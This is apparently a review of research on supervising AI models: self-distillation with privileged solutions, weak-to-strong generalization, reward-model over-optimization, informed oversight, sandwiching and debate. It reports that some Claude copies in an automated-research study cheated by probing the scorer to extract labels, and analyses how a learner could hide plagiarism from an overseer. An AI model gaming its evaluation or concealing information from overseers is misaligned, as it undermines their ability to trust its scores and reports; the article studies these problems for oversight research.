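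But the informed copy may favour steps that make sense only to someone who already knows how the solution ends. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Supervision to the Student's Learning Capacity*, tried to limit how much of this the learner has to absorb. They define the difficulty of a correction as

d = max(0, ln(p_I(a)/p_L(a)))

Here a is the informed copy's most likely token, and p_I(a) and p_L(a) are the probabilities that the informed copy and the learner give it. If the informed copy gives the token a probability of 0.9 and the learner gives it 0.3, the difficulty is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the learner instead gives it 0.001, the difficulty is ln 900, or about 6.8. If the learner gives it more than 0.9, the difficulty is zero.

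Training then maximizes the total correction while keeping the average difficulty per token within a limit, which the researchers set at 0.3. Over 100 tokens, this allows 27 corrections with a difficulty of 1.1, or four with a difficulty of 6.8. To stay within the limit, the method can show the informed copy less of the solution, though always including the final answer, or give some tokens less weight.

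Let g be the KL divergence of the informed copy from the learner at a token. In the idealized version, the learner trains on the token only if

g > λd

λ sets the penalty on difficulty. When the average difficulty exceeds the limit, λ rises and the informed copy gets less of the solution. The actual method replaces this yes-or-no rule with weights between 0 and 1.

The budget limits the total difficulty, so the rule can still keep a very hard correction. Suppose only two tokens are possible. In the example with difficulty 1.1, g is 0.79, or 0.72 per unit of difficulty. In the example with difficulty 6.8, g is 5.89, or 0.87 per unit. With a cutoff of 0.8 per unit, the rule would drop the smaller correction and keep the larger one. Yang and colleagues also clip the divergence at 0.05 per token to keep training stable. If the weights use the clipped value, the rule would drop the harder correction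 first.

Three sizes of Qwen3 model were trained and then tested on three mathematics competitions. Mean accuracy rose from 56.4% with ordinary self-distillation to 58.7% with the budget. The table separates the effects of the two controls.

| Method | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-distillation | 41.5% | 62.2% | 65.5% |
| Adjust how much of the solution the copy sees | 42.4% | 63.0% | 67.0% |
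| Adjust the weight of each token | 43.3% | 62.6% | 66.7% |
| Adjust both | 44.0% | 64.5% | 67.6% |

Each control helped at every model size, and the two together helped most. The evidence for an ideal budget is weaker. The smallest model scored 42.0% with a budget of 0.15, 41.5% with 0.2, 44.0% with 0.3, 40.8% with 0.4, 41.5% with 0.5 and 41.0% with 0.8. Only the chosen budget of 0.3 clearly beat ordinary self-distillation. If 0.3 were a real optimum, the budgets on either side of it would probably have done better than ordinary self-distillation too, but they didn't. The 2.5-point advantage amounts to about two problems, because the three competitions have only about 90 in total. The scores also come from whichever saved version of each model did best on each competition.

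### Does the solution do the work?

Self-distillation can improve a model even when the supervising copy receives no useful solution. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with thinking off, supervised by a copy with thinking on. Some supervising copies received the correct solution, some received none, and some received the solution to a different problem. The table gives the learner's average scores on the same three competitions that Yang and colleagues used.

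| What the supervising copy saw | Learner tested with thinking on | Learner tested with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1% | 19.3% |
| Correct solution | 65.0% | 33.1% |
| No solution | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| Solution to another problem | 65.1% | 33.2% |

The three kinds of training gave almost the same result when the learner was tested with thinking on. With thinking off, the learner did best when its supervisor had seen no solution. When the supervisor's thinking was off too, the learner's thinking-off scores stayed between 19.1% and 20.4%. The learner had mostly picked up the habit of reasoning at length, which the model already had with thinking on.

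Yang and colleagues describe their models as running with thinking off, but their 8-billion-parameter results are close to those that Adhinarta and colleagues report with thinking on, where the untrained model already scores 63.1%. Yang and colleagues also didn't test a supervisor that lacked the solution. Their comparison suggests that limiting difficulty improves self-distillation, but not that the learner acquires much from the solutions.

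Learning from the informed copy can make a model worse. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to match the informed copy, with thinking mode turned off for both copies. The model's score on a 30-problem competition fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%, and its average answer shrank from 3,900 tokens to 2,500. A copy that can see the solution is confident about the next step and has little reason to stop and reconsider, and the learner picks up that confidence without knowing the solution.

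The researchers then trained models in the opposite direction, away from the informed copy. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from about 26% to 73.3%, and it reached 71.5% even when the solutions were for unrelated problems. In tests by Adhinarta and colleagues, the untrained model scores 75.6% on this competition with thinking on, so the training seems to have recovered an existing ability. When He and colleagues pushed the models away more strongly, answers grew until all of them hit the length limit, and accuracy fell to zero.

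The solution does make the supervising copy better at mathematics. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) collected problems that Qwen3-8B had failed to solve in 12 attempts. In new attempts, it solved none without the solution and 59% with it. But copies with the solution flagged only 13% to 25.5% of partial answers that contained a mistake. They can often finish the learner's answer correctly without noticing where the learner went wrong.

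Qiu and Agarwal also give some of the clearest evidence that solutions can help. They turned thinking on for both copies, so the solution was the only difference the learner could learn from. Ordinary self-distillation lowered the models' scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points. A variant called Purified OPSD, which discounts whatever the teaching copy would favour from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the original model, raised them by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

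Other estimates of the solution's contribution are also small. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without a reference solution. A polished solution added 1.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of reference tested. A full reasoning trace added 2.0 points for SmolLM3-3B halfway through training. By the end, that model had fallen below its starting score with or without the trace, though it fell less with the trace.

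The kind of information may matter more than the amount. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, argues that information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, because the learner may memorize it. *Search-E1* (2026) gives the supervising copy only an outline of the searches the learner made in another attempt, without the retrieved evidence or the final answer.

### Depending on problems that someone has solved

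Many of these methods need outside supervision even though the model trains itself. The budget method from Yang and colleagues uses verified solutions, and the self-correction training from Kumar and colleagues uses correct answers. These methods can make more use of existing solutions, but they can't produce a training signal for a problem that nobody has solved or that no program can check. *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (2026) replaces verified solutions with pseudo-solutions, so it doesn't need outside answers. But if a pseudo-solution is wrong, the supervising copy will guide the learner towards the mistake.

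Outside feedback doesn't always prevent a loss of variety either. In a related method for programming, the supervising copy sees one of the learner's successful programs and the error messages from failed tests. The original evaluation used the same problems for training and testing. Adhinarta and colleagues kept half of the problems for testing and trained three models on the rest. The method lowered accuracy on the new problems by 0.5 to 9.9 points, while GRPO, the common form of pass-or-fail reinforcement learning, raised it by 2.6 to 4.9. The self-distilled models improved on the problems they practised but wrote fewer distinct programs for each one.

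A model can still use written principles and check its own work when nobody has a solution. Bai and colleagues say that AI supervision could keep up with more capable systems if the supervisor grew more capable along with them and stayed aligned with people's goals. A copy of the learner meets the first condition fairly easily, but the second is harder because the copy would share any flaw in the learner's aims. A separately trained critic might notice such a flaw even if it were weaker than the learner.

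## Can a supervisor weaker than the learner still teach it?

In experiments, a learner trained on a weaker supervisor's labels usually ends up better than the supervisor, even though the supervisor is sometimes wrong where the learner would have been right. How much better depends heavily on the task and on whether the learner could already do it before training.

### Training GPT-4 on a weaker model's labels

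Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as a stand-in for people who will one day supervise models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see what it could do with perfect supervision.

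Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (learner's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, and the larger model scores 90% after training on correct labels and 75% after training on the supervisor's labels. The PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the learner is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. A higher PGR doesn't always mean a better learner. If a supervisor scoring 85% brought the same model to 87%, the PGR would be only 0.4, but the learner would be 12 points better.

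The models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The table shows the results of plain fine-tuning, and its last column describes a further experiment that passed the labels through models of intermediate size.

| Task | Gap recovered | Effect of a larger learner, with the same supervisor | Effect of intermediate models |
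|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests with two possible answers | Over 20% even across very wide gaps, often over 50% for the largest learners | Recovery rose | Small improvement |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% across small gaps | Recovery fell | Clear improvement, especially for larger learners |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people preferred (reward modelling) | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Roughly constant | No improvement |

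The size of the gap between supervisor and learner doesn't predict recovery by itself. On the language tests, recovery rose when either model was larger, even though a larger learner widens the gap and a larger supervisor narrows it. In chess, recovery rose with a larger supervisor but fell with a larger learner. Both results suggest using the strongest supervisor available for a given learner.

### Passing labels through intermediate models

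In the intermediate-model experiment, the smallest model labelled examples for a somewhat larger one, which labelled new examples for the next, and so on for three steps. This helps most if a learner recovers much more of the gap when its supervisor is close to it. As an invented example, suppose a supervisor solves 20% of chess puzzles, and an intermediate and a large model would solve 50% and 80% after training on correct answers. If training the large model directly on the supervisor's labels recovers 10% of the gap, it reaches 26%. If each shorter step recovers 40%, the intermediate model reaches 32% and the large one about 51%. In the actual results, recovery fell with distance only in chess, where the intermediate models also helped most.

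In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) tried a similar chain on chess puzzles with newer models, ending with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 learner. They also trained a small network to estimate from the supervisor's internal activations whether each label was right, then kept only the labels it rated highest. The table shows the share of new puzzles the learner solved. When trained on the same number of correct answers, the learner solved 40.0%.

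| Source of the labels | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B supervisor | 38.1% | 44.1% |
| 8B supervisor | – | 46.1% |
| Chain of models from 0.6B upwards | 39.1% | 48.2% |

The chain added only one point without the filter and about four with it. Using the 8B model directly gave about half that gain, so the intermediate steps were useful but not essential. Training the filter also required puzzles with known answers, so this method doesn't work without correct labels.

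Filtered labels beat correct ones partly because the filter favoured easier puzzles. Some moves that the dataset counted as wrong were also better than its official answers, according to the chess program Stockfish. But choosing equally easy puzzles without filtering out wrong labels helped only the smaller learners, while the 14B learner fell from 38.1% to 35.9%.

### Why a learner can beat its labels

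A learner improves on its supervisor when it doesn't reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a learner can only fit straight lines. The correct values at three evenly spaced points are 1, 2 and 3, but the supervisor's labels are 3, 1 and 5. The closest straight line gives 2, 3 and 4. The supervisor's average squared error is (4 + 1 + 4)/3 = 3, while the learner's is 1. The supervisor's labels were too high by 1 on average, and its errors zigzagged around that average. The learner copied the overestimate in full but not the zigzag, which a straight line can't follow.

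The learner's predictions differ from the labels by 1, −2 and 1, so the average squared difference is 2, which is exactly how much the learner improved on its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this difference the misfit and prove that

learner's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The learner therefore improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with the supervisor's labels. The proof assumes that the set of functions the learner can choose from is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Fine-tuning only the last linear layer of a network satisfies this condition. The proof also assumes that the set contains the correct function and that training finds the member of the set closest to the supervisor's labels.

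The proof treats each function as a point, and the average squared difference between two functions as the squared distance between their points. The learner ends up at the point in its set nearest to the supervisor. Suppose the angle at that point between the line to the supervisor and the line to the correct function were less than 90°. Then a small step towards the correct function, which convexity allows, would bring the learner closer to the supervisor, so it would not have been at the nearest point. The angle must therefore be at least 90°. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the correct function is then at least the squared distance from the supervisor to the learner plus the squared distance from the learner to the correct function.

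Charikar and colleagues found that gain and misfit matched closely in experiments with artificial data and with predictions of molecular properties. On one molecular dataset, though, the gain was 0.04 to 0.17 smaller than the misfit for all eight supervisors. The learners' errors there ranged from 1.07 to 1.24. Subtracting the misfit from each supervisor's error still identified the best of the eight learners. To use this method, a developer would need some correct answers to calculate the supervisor's error.

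Disagreement isn't a good sign in itself. When the better model supervised the worse one, misfit matched the learner's loss instead. The smaller network also became the stronger one when both had little pretraining data, because the features the larger network learned were then less useful. In this theory, the "stronger" model is therefore the one with the better internal representation of the task, which is usually but not always the larger one.

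*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, with an additional error term when the learner's set isn't convex. A more serious limitation is that a large model may be able to fit any labels. The misfit is then zero, and the theorem guarantees only that the learner is no worse than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues likewise expect a learner trained on unlimited weak labels to imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) raises the same problem for distillation, where a learner that perfectly matches a weak teacher's token probabilities behaves exactly like that teacher. In practice, the learner gains because training stops before that point.

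### Which mistakes the learner copies

Two equally accurate supervisors can produce very different learners. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example with two groups of supervisors, each with an average squared error of 5. The learner's error is 6 when the supervisors' largest mistakes form a pattern it can represent, and 3 when they don't. The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best. For language models, a supervisor that makes random mistakes might do less harm than a more accurate one that always prefers longer answers, because a preference for length is easy to learn.

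The supervisors' labels alone may not show whether training on them helps or hurts. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same labels and the same trained learner but different correct answers. Training on one supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3 in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other. Telling the two situations apart requires at least a few correct answers.

The supervisor's gaps in knowledge can also limit the learner. In an analysis of linear regression, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that the learner filters out some of the supervisor's noise but inherits the supervisor's errors one for one in whatever it learns. If the supervisor can't represent part of the correct answer, training pushes the learner to discard that part.

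In the GPT-4 experiments, learners copied some of their supervisors' mistakes and corrected others. In many cases, learners agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of examples and the learner agrees with it on 85%, the learner must be repeating at least half of the supervisor's mistakes. Yet larger learners copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to memorize them.

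When the supervisor was much weaker, the learner's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training examples once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised recovery by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tests, but finding the peak required correct labels. Burns and colleagues therefore tried rewarding the learner for confident predictions even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest learner, this raised median recovery on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%. The same reward made small learners slightly worse, perhaps because they had less reason to be confident.

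### Critiques instead of labels

A supervisor who can't solve a problem may still notice that a solution has missed a condition. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model commented on the answer, and the strong model revised it. With critiques from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the 8-billion-parameter version went from 71.67% to 75.00% on AIME competition problems, although the critic alone solved only 40%. But the test had only 60 problems, so the gain is two more correct answers.

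The researchers learned more from a second pair, where Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) was the strong model and Phi-4-mini was the critic, because they also varied the critiques. They tested the pair on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions. The table shows the share of questions that Phi-4 got right at least once in 16 attempts.

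| What Phi-4 received | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No critique, and no chance to revise | 83.84% | 77.82% |
| A critique of each answer | 90.40% | 90.76% |
| One random critique, reused for all 16 answers | 87.37% | 88.54% |
| One critique that had spoiled a right answer, if there was one, reused for all 16 | 83.33% | 87.99% |

On IFEval, even critiques chosen because they had done harm preserved most of the gain, so the chance to revise may account for much of it. A comparison in which Phi-4 revised without any critique would have settled this. On GPQA Diamond, harmful critiques eliminated the gain, which is better evidence that the critiques' content mattered. But these questions are multiple choice, so making 16 varied guesses also helps. With one attempt per question, the critiques improved accuracy by only 1.5 points.

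Jin and colleagues then used self-distillation to train strong models to answer as if they had received a critique. The supervising copy of the model was given the critique as extra information. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a further check for relevance. Supervision therefore came from correct answers as well as from the weak critic.

Phi-4's average IFEval score rose from 61.60% to 68.74%, and most of this gain lasted until the end of training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic improved less steadily on science questions. Its score rose from 38.22% to a best of 42.67% after six passes through the data, then fell to 39.26% after ten. The researchers identified that peak using the same 121 questions on which they reported it, so it may be partly luck. They compared each model only with its own starting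 score, not with a model that critiqued itself and used the same filter, which might have improved just as much.

### Judges trained on easy problems

People could instead supervise only the problems they can judge and hope that the learner generalizes to harder ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalization. The labels are reliable but cover only the easier problems. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* on the MATH competition problems, which have five levels of difficulty. They used solutions and correctness labels for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

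The researchers expected the ability to judge solutions to carry over to harder problems better than the ability to write them. A 34-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on easy solutions solved 32.2% of test problems across all difficulty levels, compared with 35.4% after fine-tuning on solutions from every level. They also trained a judge on the easy problems to rate the steps and final answers of solutions. When they used its ratings to choose among 1,024 solutions to each problem, the 34-billion-parameter model's score rose to 52.5%. Without a judge, a model fine-tuned on easy problems scored at best 46.0%, using a majority vote over 256 solutions.

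The judge could also provide the reward in reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 34.0% of the problems, more than models trained on all five levels by either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on final answers. The supervisor wasn't weak on the easy problems, though, because the example solutions came from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which were much stronger than the models being trained. Level 5 problems are also similar to level 3 problems, so the experiment doesn't show how far a judge's ability extends.

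Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found that training on answers carries over less well as the difference in difficulty grows. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the results of thousands of language models. In their formula, a model with ability θ solves a question of difficulty β with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

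so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. They sorted each dataset into ten levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Models improved most on neighbouring levels, and on distant ones they sometimes did worse than before training. Some levels had only about 100 questions, which may have made the results noisier. The experiment also trained models to answer questions and not to judge solutions, so it doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' main result. It does suggest that small steps in task difficulty are safer for supervised fine-tuning.

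Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that are hard for models. In MATH, for example, the number of steps in a problem's solution barely correlated with the problem's difficulty for models (−0.08). So if people supervise only the problems they can check, the remaining ones may include some that are easy for the learner and some that are very hard.

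### Nine copies of Claude look for better methods

PGR is a single number that a program can calculate, so AI systems can search for methods that increase it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described a study in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did this. The supervisor was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the learner had 4 billion parameters, and the task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two human researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

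*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes several of the methods they found. One, with a PGR of 0.78, prompts the learner for its own judgment in several ways and with the two responses in both orders. It then estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on examples of that kind, and replaces each of the supervisor's labels with a probability that combines the two models' judgments. If the supervisor seems unreliable on an example, the learner's judgment gets more weight.

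The 0.97 probably overstates how well the copies did. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data in effect guided their search. Some cheated, for instance by changing one prediction at a time and using the score to work out the correct label, though Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 also isn't a direct comparison of research ability, because the human researchers had been tuning known methods rather than inventing new ones.

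Results on other tasks are better evidence that the methods work. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about double the human baseline for code. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but hurt performance on code. According to Wen and colleagues, it relied heavily on the learner's own untrained judgments, which were much weaker for code.

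Anthropic also tried the method that combines the two models' opinions on Claude Sonnet 4, using its normal training systems. The score rose by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The model's own preferences on this data weren't clear enough to correct the labels, although the researchers suspect their way of asking for those preferences was too crude. They tried only one method, so the result doesn't rule out the others. But nobody has shown that the large gains on small models carry over to a production system.

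### New ability or existing ability?

Most of this evidence suggests that weak supervision draws out ability the learner already had. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. The 0.6B supervisor scored 52.6%, and the 14B learner scored 79.4% before any training. Training on the supervisor's unfiltered labels raised the learner to 86.0%, and training on correct labels raised it to 87.0%. The PGR is 0.97, but the learner would have had a PGR of 0.78 without training, because the measure starts from the supervisor's score. The gain from training on the supervisor's labels probably didn't come from new knowledge either, for the most part, since so many labels were wrong. They may mostly have taught the learner what kind of answer the test required.

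In their chess experiments, the 0.6B supervisor solved only 6.9% of the puzzles, yet the 14B learner solved 38.1% after training on the supervisor's unfiltered labels. The learner had solved none before training, perhaps because it didn't answer in the required form. It can't have learned that much chess from such a poor player. The 38.1% result is hard to reconcile with the near-zero recovery Burns and colleagues found with their smallest chess supervisors, though the models and training methods differed.

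Burns and colleagues also found signs of existing knowledge in the learner. They trained a simple linear classifier to read the correct answers to language tests from the learner's internal activations. The classifier was right 72% of the time before the learner was trained on weak labels and 78% afterwards, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to find. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. In many cases, giving the largest models five correct examples in a prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them.

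A smaller supervisor can teach a larger learner something new if it is better at the subject. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a small model specialized in mathematics to train a larger one. The small model started well ahead on GPQA Diamond, scoring 51.8% to the larger model's 38.9%. The learner reached 54.4% with ordinary distillation and 56.5% with a method that, like delta learning, uses a contrast between models. On a test of following instructions, where the two models started almost level, ordinary distillation lowered the learner's score by 0.4 points and the contrast method raised it by 0.7.

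A judge can also help a learner improve without showing it how to do the task. If the learner can solve a hard problem once in 100 attempts, reinforcement learning on the judge's ratings could teach it to solve the problem reliably. But the judge has to recognize the rare success, and the learner may find wrong solutions that the judge rates highly.

If weak supervision mainly draws out existing ability, it should work best where the learner already has a clear idea of the right answer. Of the 2023 tasks, predicting people's preferences is the closest to aligning a model with what people want, and it had the lowest recovery. Future models will also be good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. Such a model could fit a person's labels by giving either the answer it believes is true or the answer it expects the person to give. Where the person is wrong, only the second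 fits. Burns and colleagues' learners had no specific training in imitating their small supervisors, so their experiments may make this problem look easier than it will be when people are the supervisors.

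## How much stronger must a supervisor be to judge without being fooled?

In the weak-to-strong experiments, learners often avoided copying their supervisors' mistakes. Mistakes do more damage when the supervisor judges the learner's own attempts, because reinforcement learning makes whatever scores well more common. Suppose a learner proves a theorem correctly in 1% of its attempts, and a judge accepts every correct proof and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts 10 correct proofs and about 20 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the proofs it rewards are wrong even though 98% of its judgments are correct.

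If the learner proves a theorem half the time, about 98% of the proofs the same judge accepts would be correct. Harder problems therefore need a more accurate judge. The judge's error rate can also rise during training, as the mistakes it overlooks become more common among the wrong proofs. A supervisor may be far enough ahead to give the learner better examples but not far enough ahead to grade its work.

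### When the answer doesn't show what is wrong with it

Even a very capable judge can fail if the answer doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. Suppose a learner has to write an original story and instead reproduces an obscure one from its training data. A brilliant critic who has never read that story would give it a high score. To judge it properly, the critic needs to know how the learner produced the text. Paul Christiano, who used plagiarism in art as an example, calls this the informed oversight problem.

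Arbital's *Informed oversight* discusses one possible solution: let the overseer see the learner's thought processes, so that the overseer can use all the information the learner had. But this requires some understanding of how the learner works internally, and a solution that didn't would be more useful. The problem is easier when the learner can justify its answer, as it can with a sudoku puzzle.

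Christiano also considered having the learner explain each answer and rewarding informative explanations. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this can fail when a good explanation would lower the overseer's rating. Suppose the copied story scores 8 if nobody notices the copying and 1 if the explanation reveals it, and an informative explanation adds 3. The learner then earns 8 by concealing the copying and 4 by disclosing it. An original story that scores 6 would earn 9 with its explanation, so training would favour honesty. But if the learner's best original story scores only 4, it would earn 7, and training would favour the concealed copy.

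### How scores and quality come apart

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a model optimizes its answers for an imperfect judge. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. When a language model optimized its answers for one of these smaller judges, the judge's scores kept rising, but true quality rose at first and then fell, a pattern researchers call over-optimization.

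The researchers used two kinds of optimization: reinforcement learning on the judge's scores, and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence of the optimized model from the original. The gain in true quality is then approximately

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

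Here α reflects how much quality improves early on, and β how strongly the judge's errors reduce it later. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the formula shows how many answers a judge can safely choose from. The table uses α = 1 and two invented values of β.

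| Answers to choose from | True gain with a weaker judge (β = 0.25) | True gain with a better judge (β = 0.125) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 150 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

The weaker judge does best when choosing among about 150 answers, and choosing among more makes its picks worse. The better judge wouldn't peak until about 24 million. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the judges got larger. More training data also helped, but judges of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

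Gao and colleagues compared learners with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same judge. True quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both learners, and the judge overestimated both by about the same amount. If the judge's lead over the learner determined when it failed, quality should have peaked sooner for the larger learner. The judge had only 12 million parameters, a hundredth of the smaller learner's size, yet optimizing for its scores still improved both learners at first. These results suggest that a judge's accuracy matters more than its size relative to the learner. But the researchers tried only two sizes of learner, and they didn't think these models were capable of deliberately manipulating a judge. A more capable learner might find errors that these learners missed.

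*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate judge. It used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

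*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the position of the peak must depend on how many comparisons the judge learned from. A fixed limit on how far the learner can move from its starting point could therefore be too strict for a judge trained on many comparisons and too loose for one trained on few.

Developers can also retrain the judge on the learner's latest answers. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting training into k rounds would add βd ln k to the final gain if α and β stayed the same each time. They didn't test this prediction.

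### People working with an unreliable model

A person can also judge answers with a model's help. Ajeya Cotra proposed testing this with sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task where a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and experts check the results at the end.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from specialized exams, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to read. The researchers used known answers in place of the experts.

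| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Vote of four people working alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people working with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

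A person working with the model did about ten points better than the model alone, even though the model alone did better than the person alone. People found ways to catch the model's mistakes. On the exam questions, for example, they asked it in separate conversations whether each option was true and looked for contradictions. On the stories, they asked it for quotations and searched the text for them.

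However, help from the model also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. Group votes with 99% confidence, the highest possible, were right on 81% of exam questions and 88% of story questions. The researchers had also excluded one unusually good participant from each group of five, because the design requires people who need help. Unlike real supervisors, participants saw the right answer after each question, though their accuracy improved by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the test. The assistant was also trained to be helpful in general, not to persuade these particular people.

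### Debates before a weaker judge

Debate is a harder test, because at least one model is arguing for a wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The judges saw the debaters' arguments, along with quotations that a program had checked against the text. Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly without help, 78% after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% after a debate. Model judges scored 48%, 54% and 76%.

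The researchers also had a model choose the most persuasive of several arguments, a form of best-of-n sampling. This made the judge less accurate with a single adviser, but it made the judge more accurate in a debate because debaters became better at defending the right answer than the wrong one. Pressure to persuade a judge can therefore be useful if an opponent is under the same pressure.

But these judges lacked information, not necessarily ability. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge saw everything the debaters did. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four models judged the text-only questions. Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better alone than with a debate. GPT-3.5 did better with a debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemini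 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, did worse with a debate. These results are consistent with the idea that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, but only one of the four judges benefited, and its p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence given several comparisons.

Kenton and colleagues also examined cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen. Judges mostly agreed with the adviser whether it was right or wrong, so training on their decisions could reinforce its mistakes. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges rejected many more of the adviser's wrong choices, but also more of its right ones.

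Experiments with more recent models show more clearly when an opponent helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one copy of a model proposed an answer and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The judge's score was macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect answers, so accepting every answer earns a low score. The table compares the judge's scores after a debate with its scores after hearing only the proposer.

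| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the debater solves | Problems the judge solves | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
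| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |

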